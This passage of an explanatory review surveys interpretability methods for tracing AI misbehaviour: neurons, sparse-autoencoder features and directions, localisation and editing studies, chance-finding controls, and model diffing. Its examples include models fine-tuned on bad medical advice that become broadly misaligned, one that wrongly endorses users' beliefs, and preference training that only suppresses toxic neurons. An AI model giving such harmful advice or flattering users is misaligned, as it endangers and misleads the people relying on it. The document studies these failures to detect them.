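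On this account, most of the remaining apparent polysemanticity comes from neurons extending what they already detect, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". If most neurons develop this way, an odd mixture of documents at the top of a ranking could reflect how the neuron developed, and a researcher could check by looking at earlier saved versions of the model.

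A preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron as separate "poles". Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job and on which weak activations the auditor ignores. For instance, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines.

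The sceptics cited in *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* include Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considered the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Linda Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where there is more need to save space, but not among MLP neurons, because having it everywhere would create too much interference. If Linsefors is right, a study of MLPs can use neurons directly, but a study of the residual stream still needs some way of separating overlapping concepts.

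### Goodfire's tests on a large language model

In November, Tigges and colleagues published measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model consists of many small MLPs called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The picked experts have 4,096 neurons per layer in total. When the team kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by 2.9%.

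Tigges and colleagues then had AI agents study individual neurons and describe them in words. Given only a description, a judge model was 95% accurate at telling a passage that activates the neuron from random text. A model could also use the descriptions to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. When the neuron was ablated, substituting the simulated values undid 73% of the recoverable damage.

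Comparison with random text is an easy test. If a neuron responds to advice to stop taking a drug, the description "medical text" would pass nearly as well as the correct one, but it would misleadingly explain why a fine-tuned model gives harmful advice. The simulation is a harder test because it must predict the strength of each activation, but it covers only strong activations.

The team also sorted each neuron's activations into modes by which earlier neurons drive it and how its output affects later ones. Most neurons have a single or dominant mode, though some are polysemantic, and one neuron for Colorado has a rare mode for tornadoes. Modes could help with attribution, because a researcher who knew which mode was active in a harmful answer could discard the documents that activate the neuron in another mode. This would remove the Korean pages from the earlier example.

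An independent test, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), found the network less sparse than the 2.9% figure suggests. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has one shared expert that is always on, which Goodfire left untouched. With that expert counted, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. The same group also tested 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in each. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest version to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons.

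Numbers of this size are for everything a model needs to predict ordinary text. One behaviour can depend on far fewer neurons, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. The average loss can also mislead in the other direction, because hostile replies are so rare in ordinary text that ablation could destroy the model's ability to write them without changing the average much.

Goodfire's choice of a mixture-of-experts model may have helped as well. Herbst, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found that neurons in experts are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary MLPs, and that the difference grows when the router uses a smaller share of the experts. This may be partly because the router sorts the tokens first. When inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens in two other mixture-of-experts models with a standard clustering algorithm instead of the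 router, the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet run this check on Goodfire's model.

In another reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) returns to the problem Bolukbasi and colleagues raised, that how legible a neuron looks depends on the texts used to study it. testingthewaters asks for tests on jailbreaks, malicious prompts, nonsense, system prompts and patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself. This is probably the most important of the objections for research on unaligned output, since harmful behaviour often appears on unusual prompts. A neuron with a clear role in ordinary web text may do something else when a user is trying to break the model's safety training.

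### Judging a neuron by its output

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct promotes "John" in two unrelated contexts, a question about a password cracker called John the Ripper and a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. An automated description of what activates this neuron does not mention John. Seen from its inputs, the neuron looks polysemantic, but its output has a single meaning. (Its activations are negative in these cases, so it is the reverse of its output vector that promotes the name.)

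In the cases they sampled, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the meaning stayed roughly the same across most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact.

To interpret the outputs, they used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each later activation changes with each earlier one. The lens averages these tables over many tokens and uses the result to translate an intermediate vector into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some tokens contribute very noisy gradients, which corrupt the average, and they offer an improved version of the lens. The 1% figure therefore depends on an imperfect tool and might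 miss concepts that the lens cannot translate into words.

Even if the figure is right, ranking a corpus by the John neuron's activation would still return unrelated documents, mixing pages about hacking tools with pages about the Bible. That mixture is appropriate for finding where the model learned to write "John", but unhelpful for finding where it learned who wrote the Gospel.

Researchers call a unit monosemantic when it has a single meaning, but they judge this in different ways. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists criteria that include activating on a coherent set of inputs and playing a single causal role. A unit can meet one criterion and fail another, as the John neuron does. A single causal role is enough to explain an output, but ranking documents by activation requires a unit that activates on coherent inputs. Much of the 2026 evidence for neurons concerns their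 causal roles, so it supports tracing outputs to neurons more than tracing neurons to documents.

### SAE features on the same terms

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were meant to produce units that respond to coherent sets of inputs, and to some extent they do. Freeman, Sumers and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The features responded to the same concept in different languages and in images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. Many responded both to instances of a concept and to abstract discussion of it. Such a feature can group documents that share little wording. But it might activate as strongly on an article warning readers about a scam as on the scam itself, and training on the two could affect a model very differently.

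Many of the weaknesses of SAE features come from how the SAE learns. In simplified form, its training minimises

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ × sparsity penalty

where ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of the activation vector h, and λ sets how heavily to penalise the use of many features at once. Only the first term has a direct connection to the model's behaviour, as *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes. The penalty favours whatever description uses the fewest active features, even if the model itself does not divide concepts that way.

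One consequence is feature splitting, in which the SAE learns, for example, separate features for commas and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Another is absorption. Suppose an SAE has one feature for female names and another for "Lily". Representing "Lily" with both requires two active features, but if the "Lily" feature also includes the direction for female names, that feature alone is enough. The general feature then learns to respond to female names except Lily (an example from *Tree SAE*, 2026). A larger SAE has more room for specialised features, which makes splitting worse.

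Both problems can distort a search for documents. If an SAE has absorbed blackmail into a separate feature, ranking documents by the feature for threats will miss the blackmail, which may be what the researcher needed to find. Using several features together, as Vetter and colleagues did, should fill some of these gaps if the researcher knows which features belong together.

An SAE also leaves out part of the activation. Bushnaq estimated in a 2024 comment (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*) that replacing one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction usually makes the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. SAEs have changed since then, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) still lists the omitted part as a problem, because it has predictable structure and can carry behaviour that the features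 miss. Bushnaq's comparison is also a reason for caution about Goodfire's 2.9%, since a small rise in loss can be equivalent to a large reduction in training compute.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct its data well without learning the right features. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that across 200 training runs, SAEs reconstructed their data almost perfectly but never recovered the full set of features. Doubling the length of training made no difference. Features can also change with the random seed, so two teams studying the same model may rank documents by different units. Neurons do not have this problem because they are part of the model.

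Neurons are already part of the model, whereas an SAE has to be trained separately and can be very large. The SAE that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama 3.1 8B has 131,000 features, each with one vector of 4,096 numbers for detecting it and another for adding it back. That makes about 1.1 billion weights for a single layer. SAEs of this size for all 32 layers would have about 34 billion weights, more than four times as many as the model itself. Researchers can often download an SAE for a popular open model, but they would have to train one for a new or private model.

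An SAE is also unlikely to learn a feature for a concept that rarely occurs in its training text, because its loss is averaged over the activations from that text. An SAE trained before a model's fine-tuning may have no feature for a behaviour that the model learned only during fine-tuning. A researcher's choice of texts doesn't affect which neurons exist, although it does affect how they are described. Reading the texts that most strongly activate a feature or neuron can also be misleading, since *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* warns that such texts can support a confident description of a random direction.

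### Directions

A direction made from labelled examples requires much less training and can combine many neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, gave more complete and understandable explanations of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, than neurons did. AlexNet is a much older kind of network than today's language models, so the result may not apply to them.

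The comparison is closer in recent language models. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by their descriptions and used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than keyword or similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

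Researchers can use a direction built from labelled examples to find only what they already had in mind when they built it. If the harmful examples are all rude and the harmless ones all polite, the direction will probably capture rudeness, and a document search that uses it will miss a politely written page of dangerous medical advice.

### Matching the unit to the question

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim to understand a model's mechanisms fully by breaking the model into interpretable components and describing how they interact. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help safety within 18 months. Its reasons include the need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and a concern that models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. Google DeepMind's team had described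 a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of the Anthropic team's new priorities is finding the root causes of unwanted behaviour, which does not require explaining the whole model. But a researcher who understands only some of the units cannot rule out that others also produce the behaviour, so they still need to intervene and measure the result to support a claim about its cause.

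Neurons suit narrow questions, such as why a model named the wrong author or chose one word over another. Researchers know exactly where each neuron sits in the computation, training changed its weights directly, and an influence function can measure its activation on the prompt. A researcher tracing a fact will probably need a group of neurons, and should analyse positive and negative activations separately because different texts can produce them.

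SAE features are better than single neurons for tracing a broad trait such as malice to documents with many different wordings. They also suit cases where nobody knows in advance which trait has changed, though comparing a fine-tuned model's neurons with its base model's is now an alternative. When the trait is known and good contrasting examples exist, a direction in activation space takes the least work.

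For the model trained on bad medical advice, this favours the SAE features that Vetter and colleagues chose, because the model's misaligned answers cover topics ranging from relationships to money. Neurons would be more useful for explaining a single answer, such as why the model recommended a particular dose.

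## What finding a neuron does not show

Suppose a researcher sets one neuron to zero and a model stops telling users to give up their medication. This result alone does not show that the neuron contained the bad advice, or that the documents which shaped the neuron are to blame. Together, these conclusions involve four claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
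| The neuron affects the output | Changing its activation changes the output on new prompts, and by more than changing random neurons does |
| The neuron stores the behaviour | Training wrote the behaviour into the neuron's own weights |
| The neuron is the only route to the behaviour | With the neuron switched off, a search for other routes finds none |
| Particular documents put the behaviour there | Training without those documents makes both the neuron's role and the behaviour weaker |

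Most studies that search for neurons test only whether those neurons affect the model's output. Research on where models store information has mainly used facts and memorised passages, because it is easy to check whether a model can still produce them.

### Locating a fact and editing it

If one layer of a model stores a fact, that layer should be the best place to change it. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this on GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They worked with whole MLP layers, not neurons, and located facts by a method called causal tracing. In their example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" cuts this to 0.001. The researcher then repeats the noisy run, but restores the MLP outputs of a few adjacent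 layers to their values from the clean run, and measures how much of the lost probability returns:

tracing effect = (p(restored) − p(noisy)) / (p(clean) − p(noisy))

If restoring some layers raised the probability to 0.47, their tracing effect would be about 0.51.

To edit facts, the team used ROME, which changes the output weights of one MLP layer so that the model completes a prompt with a chosen false answer. They edited 652 facts that GPT-J knew, trying nine layers. Edits did not work better at layers with strong tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

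Those figures partly reflect how well ROME works. Its average success was above 96% at every layer except the last, which leaves little variation for the tracing effect to explain. But the team also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Across all of these, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more to explain, yet the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

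Correcting a false claim by editing a layer is not evidence that training put the claim in that layer. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so an edit to one layer can override information from another. Causal tracing finds where the model carries information about a fact during a run, which need not be where an edit can change the answer.

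### Knowledge neurons and grammar

The knowledge neurons that Dai and colleagues found in BERT affect the output, since setting them to zero made the right answer less probable. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) doubted that such neurons store knowledge. They ran the same search on a rule of grammar, using 1,000 pairs of sentences such as "Carl cures those horses" and the ungrammatical "Carl cures that horses". The search found one neuron for singular words and one for plural words, so the rule looked about as localised as a fact.

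Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including words such as "several" that the search had not used. It also affected "scattered", which often accompanies plural nouns but does not require one, as in "scattered rioting". The neuron therefore seems to reflect which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing the neurons rarely changed which word the model preferred. Across several sets of sentences, the largest drop in accuracy was from 100% to 94.8%. For facts, the team cites an earlier evaluation in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended answer between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

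ROME changes answers far more reliably, but its edits are narrow. After one edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that the capital of Canada is Rome, but when given a sentence beginning with "Ottawa", it still called Ottawa the capital of Canada. Another edit made it recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP layers store patterns of expression, not knowledge.

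The reversed sentence is a demanding test because a model might learn the two directions of a fact separately. That possibility is also a problem for data attribution, because documents that state a fact in one order may have shaped different weights from documents that state it in the other. A researcher who starts from the neurons behind one wording of a false claim could then miss much of the text the model learned it from.

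### Tests with a known location

Neither of these studies could check its answer against the true location of a fact, because nobody knew that location. In *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) avoided this problem by choosing the location themselves. They took 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, after their models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked 0.1% or 1% of a model's neurons at random and trained only those neurons' output vectors until the model could reproduce the sentence.

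Next, they tested whether five search methods could find the chosen neurons. The best, Hard Concrete, learns a gate for each neuron while the model's weights stay fixed. Training closes as many gates as possible while still letting the model reproduce the sentence. When 0.1% of neurons held the sentence and the method could select 0.5% of all neurons, it found more than 80% of the chosen ones in three of the four models. A random selection would have found about 0.5% of them. All five methods did far better than chance, including the integrated gradients method that Dai and colleagues used.

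This is good evidence that a search can find neurons that store a text, but the test was easier than a real case. The rest of the model was frozen, so the sentence could not spread to other weights. Chang and colleagues therefore ran a second test on passages that models had memorised during ordinary pre-training. They did not know where these passages were stored, so they set to zero the 0.5% of neurons that each method picked. They then measured how many tokens the model still predicted correctly, both in the target passage and in other memorised passages. These are the results for Pythia 6.9B, an open model with public training data.

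| Neurons set to zero | Fall in accuracy on the target passage | Fall on other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|
| Picked by Hard Concrete | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Picked by integrated gradients | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
| Picked at random | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The neurons clearly matter to the passage, but they are not specific to it. Removing them sometimes also damaged the model's memory of related texts. For example, removing the neurons for one postal address made the model forget other addresses too. Either the search was imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for several similar passages.

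*LACUNA* (Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that separates storage from behaviour more sharply. The team continued pre-training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on ordinary text mixed with the personal details of 1,200 fictional people, divided into six groups. Ordinary text could change any weight, but each group's details could change only a random 5% of the eligible weights, with a different 5% for each group. The team then applied three unlearning methods, which try to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and checked which weights the methods had changed.

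Their measure is the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details gets a higher score for change than a weight that does not, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method, SimNPO, reached only 0.515. It nevertheless suppressed the addresses almost as well as a method that the team had told which weights to change, which scored 0.915. The difference appeared when they fine-tuned the models on other people's details and prompted them again. Some addresses returned after SimNPO and many after the other two methods, while the method with the true locations leaked the fewest. (For phone and licence numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.)

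So a model can stop producing something even though the weights that store it barely change. The result is less informative about searches for neurons, because the chosen weights were scattered at random. Nearly every neuron had some weights that held the details and many that did not, so a method that selects whole neurons could hardly have scored above chance. Boglioni and colleagues also acknowledge that a model trained in the usual way may not keep its memories in a small set of weights.

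### Other routes to the same behaviour

Even if a neuron stores a behaviour, other parts of the model may also be able to produce it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family as it completed factual statements. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In one example, when they did this to layer 18, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more to the right answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less.

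Over 1,209 prompts, these two responses together made up for about 70% of the lost logit when the team ablated middle layers. At that rate, a layer that directly contributes 2.0 logits would seem to contribute only 0.6 in an ablation test. A small ablation effect is therefore weak evidence that a unit does nothing. *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, a later study of individual neurons, explains much of this compensation as the removal of opposition that already existed before the ablation. This explanation fits the late MLP layers well, but less obviously fits an attention layer that takes on a larger role.

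More recent studies show that different sets of parts can each produce a behaviour even in an undamaged model. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for circuits, meaning sets of connections between attention heads and MLP layers. The model's task, of the kind used to test RelP, was to name the person Tom gave a ball to. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both. Each circuit got every answer right with all other connections set to zero.

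The circuits are less independent than you might expect from the 4.1%. When the team removed either circuit from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, roughly the level of guessing between the two names, even though more than 90% of the other circuit was still in place. The shared connections probably matter a great deal, and the team found a core of three connections that gets 86.7% of answers right by itself. Removing all three from the circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%. When the team searched again without allowing the three, they found no circuit for the whole task with an accuracy above 80%. But when they split the sentences by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each half without the core.

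Testing units one at a time can also easily miss something important. Removing any one of the core's three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. A researcher who removed only one at a time would have concluded that none of the three mattered.

Different circuits may be different samples of one mechanism. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a copying task. They used common words in some searches and rare words in others, and repeated each search three times. The circuits for common and rare words had different connections, but circuits found with one kind of word also worked on the others. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most circuits gave at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

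To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small models on a task with two rules that relied on different components, and the method detected the difference. They also found that the way a circuit is tested can make it look far better than it is. Keeping every connection leaving a circuit's components, instead of only those the search selected, raised measured accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points.

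The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because Chen and colleagues deliberately designed their searches to find different circuits, while Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated an ordinary search. Both used narrow tasks with one-word answers, so it is unclear how many separate circuits can produce a behaviour as broad as giving bad advice. For attribution, the risk is that each circuit traces back to different documents. A researcher can check this by repeating the search, tracing documents from each circuit found and seeing which documents recur.

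### Controls for chance findings

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. They had made thousands of comparisons without correcting for those that would succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar weakness. As a demonstration, 300 sentences from film reviews were run through an untrained version of BERT with random weights. Several components of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

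Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the correlations. Without a correction, testing all 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B at the usual 5% threshold would flag about 23,000 that have no real connection to the behaviour. The probe is a harder case because even random weights preserve some information about which words are in a sentence. Its accuracy can therefore be well above chance without showing that training taught the network anything about sentiment. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that other researchers have also found plausible SAE features and causal explanations in random networks.

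Researchers can test a neuron-level finding by repeating the analysis on something that cannot contain the mechanism and checking whether they still find one. Randomising the weights works for a probe, but is less useful for studying bad advice because a random network cannot write advice. The model before fine-tuning, or a copy fine-tuned on sound answers, is a better comparison. Researchers can also shuffle the labels on the harmful and harmless texts, or rotate the activations at random so that each coordinate is a mixture of neurons rather than a single neuron.

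Random neurons are the simplest control for an ablation. Suppose a researcher ablates 50 neurons and compares the result with the effects of B random sets of the same size, taken from the same layers. The chance of a result this strong, if the chosen neurons were nothing special, is

p = (1 + number of random sets with at least as large an effect) / (1 + B)

If ablating the chosen neurons has a larger effect than ablating any of 20 random sets, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The random sets should also have activations of similar size to those of the chosen neurons. Otherwise, the test may only show that ablating very active neurons does more damage.

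The prompts for the final test should also be new. The neurons that score highest among hundreds of thousands do so partly by luck, so their effect will look too large on the prompts used to select them. Repeating the search with new seeds and prompts shows how stable the result is, but a method can return the same neurons every time and still overlook others that would work equally well. Similarly, in *Weight Patching* (2026), two ways of scoring interventions on Llama 3.1 8B picked out nearly the same attention heads and neurons for one task. This agreement makes it unlikely that the choice of measure produced the result, but it does not rule out that other components could produce the same behaviour.

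### What a causal role is enough for

Much of what localisation shows still holds despite these criticisms. If ablating a unit makes a behaviour rarer, steering with it makes the behaviour more common, and both effects carry over to new prompts, the unit has a causal role in that model, whether or not it stores anything. Steering alone is weaker evidence, since it can work even if the model was not using the vector. Chen and colleagues themselves say the circuits they found are causally relevant, and object only to calling any one of them the mechanism.

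By this standard, the case for the five attention heads behind the risky financial advice is fairly strong, since restoring them to their state before fine-tuning made misaligned answers much rarer and restoring random heads did not. The remaining misaligned answers could come from other routes or from parts of the same route outside those five heads.

Knowing that a neuron helps cause a behaviour is enough for some practical purposes. A developer who wants to detect bad advice, or suppress it while the model runs, needs a unit that reliably correlates with the behaviour and can change it. Removing the behaviour permanently requires knowing more about how the model stores it, because further fine-tuning may bring back a behaviour that an intervention only suppressed. Attributing the behaviour to particular documents requires evidence about training.

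### From a neuron to the data behind it

In the test with chosen neurons, Chang and colleagues knew which data had shaped the neurons' output vectors because they had trained those vectors on a single sentence. An ordinary neuron was trained on billions of documents. If it helps the model recall several postal addresses, many of the documents that shaped it will have nothing to do with the address under investigation.

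An exact copy of a training document in a model's output does not prove that the document caused the output. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) concludes that Pythia models use general language ability to guess a significant share of the passages they can complete word for word. In those cases, removing the document from the training data would make little difference, even though a search of the data would find a perfect match. The study examined only attention weights and did not confirm its results by ablation, so it does not show which neurons are involved.

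In the model trained on bad medical advice, fine-tuning could have left a neuron's own weights almost unchanged but altered earlier layers so that the neuron is active more often. Ablating the neuron would then make misaligned answers rarer, even though its output vector came from pre-training and only its increased activity came from fine-tuning. To separate the effects of the two training stages, a researcher has to compare the model with its earlier versions.

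## Telling pre-training from fine-tuning by comparing models

Model diffing means comparing two related models. Anthropic compares it to the "diff" tool in software, which lets a programmer review the 50 lines that changed instead of rereading a million. A language model has no lines to read, and fine-tuning can change every weight slightly, so most studies compare activations, then intervene to find out which differences affect behaviour.

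### Comparing two models step by step

Take the model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. A researcher runs the same texts through this model and an earlier version of it, recording each unit's activation at every token. Averaging over the texts gives one number per unit for each model, and subtracting gives the unit's shift:

shift = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

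The researcher ranks the units by shift, then tests whether the top ones can steer a well-behaved model towards misaligned answers and the misaligned model away from them.

*Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* applies this procedure to models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, using SAEs trained on the models before that fine-tuning. It first takes the difference between the two average activation vectors, then projects it onto the SAE's features to see which ones account for it. Features for villains and gaslighting were among those that became more active.

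Wang and colleagues had used the same approach on GPT-4o. They found several features for misaligned characters. A feature they called the toxic persona controlled emergent misalignment most strongly, and its activation also predicted whether a fine-tuned model would be misaligned. They had trained the SAE on GPT-4o before the harmful fine-tuning, so the toxic persona feature already existed before the model was trained on the bad advice. Fine-tuning the misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples restored its alignment.

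### Choosing the reference model

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the obvious reference, the model just before fine-tuning, picks up everything that fine-tuning changed. A model fine-tuned on medical answers learns to write about medicine, at a certain length and in a certain tone, whether or not the advice was good. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that these changes are easy to detect even when both models are given random text. Steering with the average difference in activations made the model write text resembling its fine-tuning data.

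A second model, fine-tuned on sound answers to medical questions, is a better reference because it has gone through most of the same changes. Suppose two features have these average activations:

| Feature | Original model | After sound advice | After harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Villains | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

The medical feature shifts by 0.52 relative to the original model, far more than the villain feature's 0.07. Relative to the model trained on sound advice, the medical feature shifts by only 0.02, and the villain feature ranks first.

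The more closely the two datasets match, the more reliable this comparison is. If the harmful answers are also more confident than the sound ones, features for confidence will rank highly. The comparison also cancels out any harm that both fine-tunes caused. For example, training on almost anything may weaken some of a model's earlier safety training, and seeing that effect requires a comparison with the original model.

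A feature found in a study's original model may not come from pre-training, because many studies start from a model that its developer has already fine-tuned to act as an assistant. Determining whether the feature came from pre-training or the developer's fine-tuning requires the base model, which has only been through pre-training, or a series of saved versions like those of OLMo 3.

### Large shifts and real causes

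Researchers usually steer with only the units whose activations shifted most, because testing every unit would take too much compute. They may therefore miss a more important unit whose activation changed less. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) describe this as a weakness of OpenAI's work on the toxic persona. Their alternative ranks features by their estimated effect and needs only the misaligned model.

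They collect prompts that the model sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each answer, they estimate how much less likely it would become if a feature were held at its usual level during the prompt:

attribution = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation vector at a token of the prompt, ā is its average over many other prompts, and d is the feature's vector. The gradient g is the rate at which the answer's loss changes with a, and a lower loss means a more likely answer. If (a − ā)·d is 2 and g·d is −0.3, the attribution is 0.6, so holding the feature at its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. Like attribution patching, this estimate is less accurate when the gradient is not constant.

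They then subtract the attribution for the good answer from the attribution for the bad one. Both answers follow the same prompt, so a is the same and only the gradients differ. A feature that makes every answer more fluent therefore cancels out.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tried this on a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They steered with the 100 features with the largest attribution differences, then with the 100 with the largest activation differences from an aligned model. By GPT-5's judgement, the attribution list contained more features that could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was similar with 148 pairs for a model that sometimes wrongly endorsed users' beliefs.

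The same feature ranked first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than steering with any other feature on either list. It promotes words such as "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable", and the web texts that activate it most are heated political arguments. Dupre la Tour and Mossing call it the "provocative" feature. If the same feature can drive two such different failings, finding it does not tell a researcher which fine-tuning data the model saw.

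This method uses a single model, so it cannot show when a unit appeared either. A researcher could use attribution to find the unit, then look for it in earlier versions of the model.

### What preference training does to toxic neurons

Lee and colleagues' work on GPT-2 is one of the clearest cases of fine-tuning that leaves a unit in place. After finding the neurons whose output vectors promote insults, Lee and colleagues trained the model to be less toxic with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training. DPO takes pairs of answers to one prompt and minimises

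loss = −log σ(β × (r₊ − r₋))

where r₊ is the log of how much more likely the preferred answer has become since training began, r₋ is the same for the rejected answer, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The team made 24,576 pairs from the openings of Wikipedia sentences. GPT-2's own continuation was the preferred one, and a version pushed towards toxicity was the rejected one.

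The average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, but the weights hardly changed. Every set of parameters, including the toxic neurons' input and output vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. The neurons' activations fell instead. In GPT-2, which has no gate, a neuron's activation depends on the dot product of a single input vector k with the residual stream x. Suppose k·x was 2 before fine-tuning, which gives an activation of about 1.95. If small changes in many earlier layers together shift x so that k·x becomes −0.5, the activation drops to about −0.15. The neuron could still promote an insult, but the residual stream no longer activates it. When Lee and colleagues reactivated these neurons, the model became toxic again.

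So pre-training formed the toxic output vectors, and preference training reduced their use. But the drop in these neurons' activations might explain only some of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) measured how much. They repeated the training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each model as it was before DPO, they set the 256 most toxic neurons to their average activations after DPO. If the drop in those activations were the whole explanation, toxicity should have fallen as far as it did with DPO.

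| Model | Toxicity before | With the 256 neurons changed | After DPO | Share of the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% |

Most of the effect came from small shifts in very many neurons. Between 52% and 58% of all neurons came to contribute less to the toxic direction, and the rest contributed more. Many of the helpful changes were in neurons that a search for toxic words would miss. For instance, a neuron whose output vector points away from toxicity adds to toxicity when its activation is negative. Yang and colleagues first changed only the neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations, which left toxicity at 0.502 in Mistral. Also changing the neurons with anti-toxic vectors and negative activations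 lowered it to 0.307.

Changing every neuron that had moved away from toxicity reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. In Llama and Gemma, it achieved about 85% and 94% of DPO's reduction. These results are less impressive than they sound, because the team left out the neurons that had moved toward toxicity.

Yang and colleagues agree with Lee and colleagues that DPO barely changes neurons' output vectors, but the two groups disagree about whether a few neurons explain DPO's effect. Yang and colleagues have stronger evidence on this question because they test four models and measure the effect directly. A list of toxic neurons may therefore help researchers trace an insult to the pre-training text behind it but leave out most of what preference training did. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* similarly finds that the neurons for safety and helpfulness overlap heavily,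 but that safety and helpfulness require different activation patterns.

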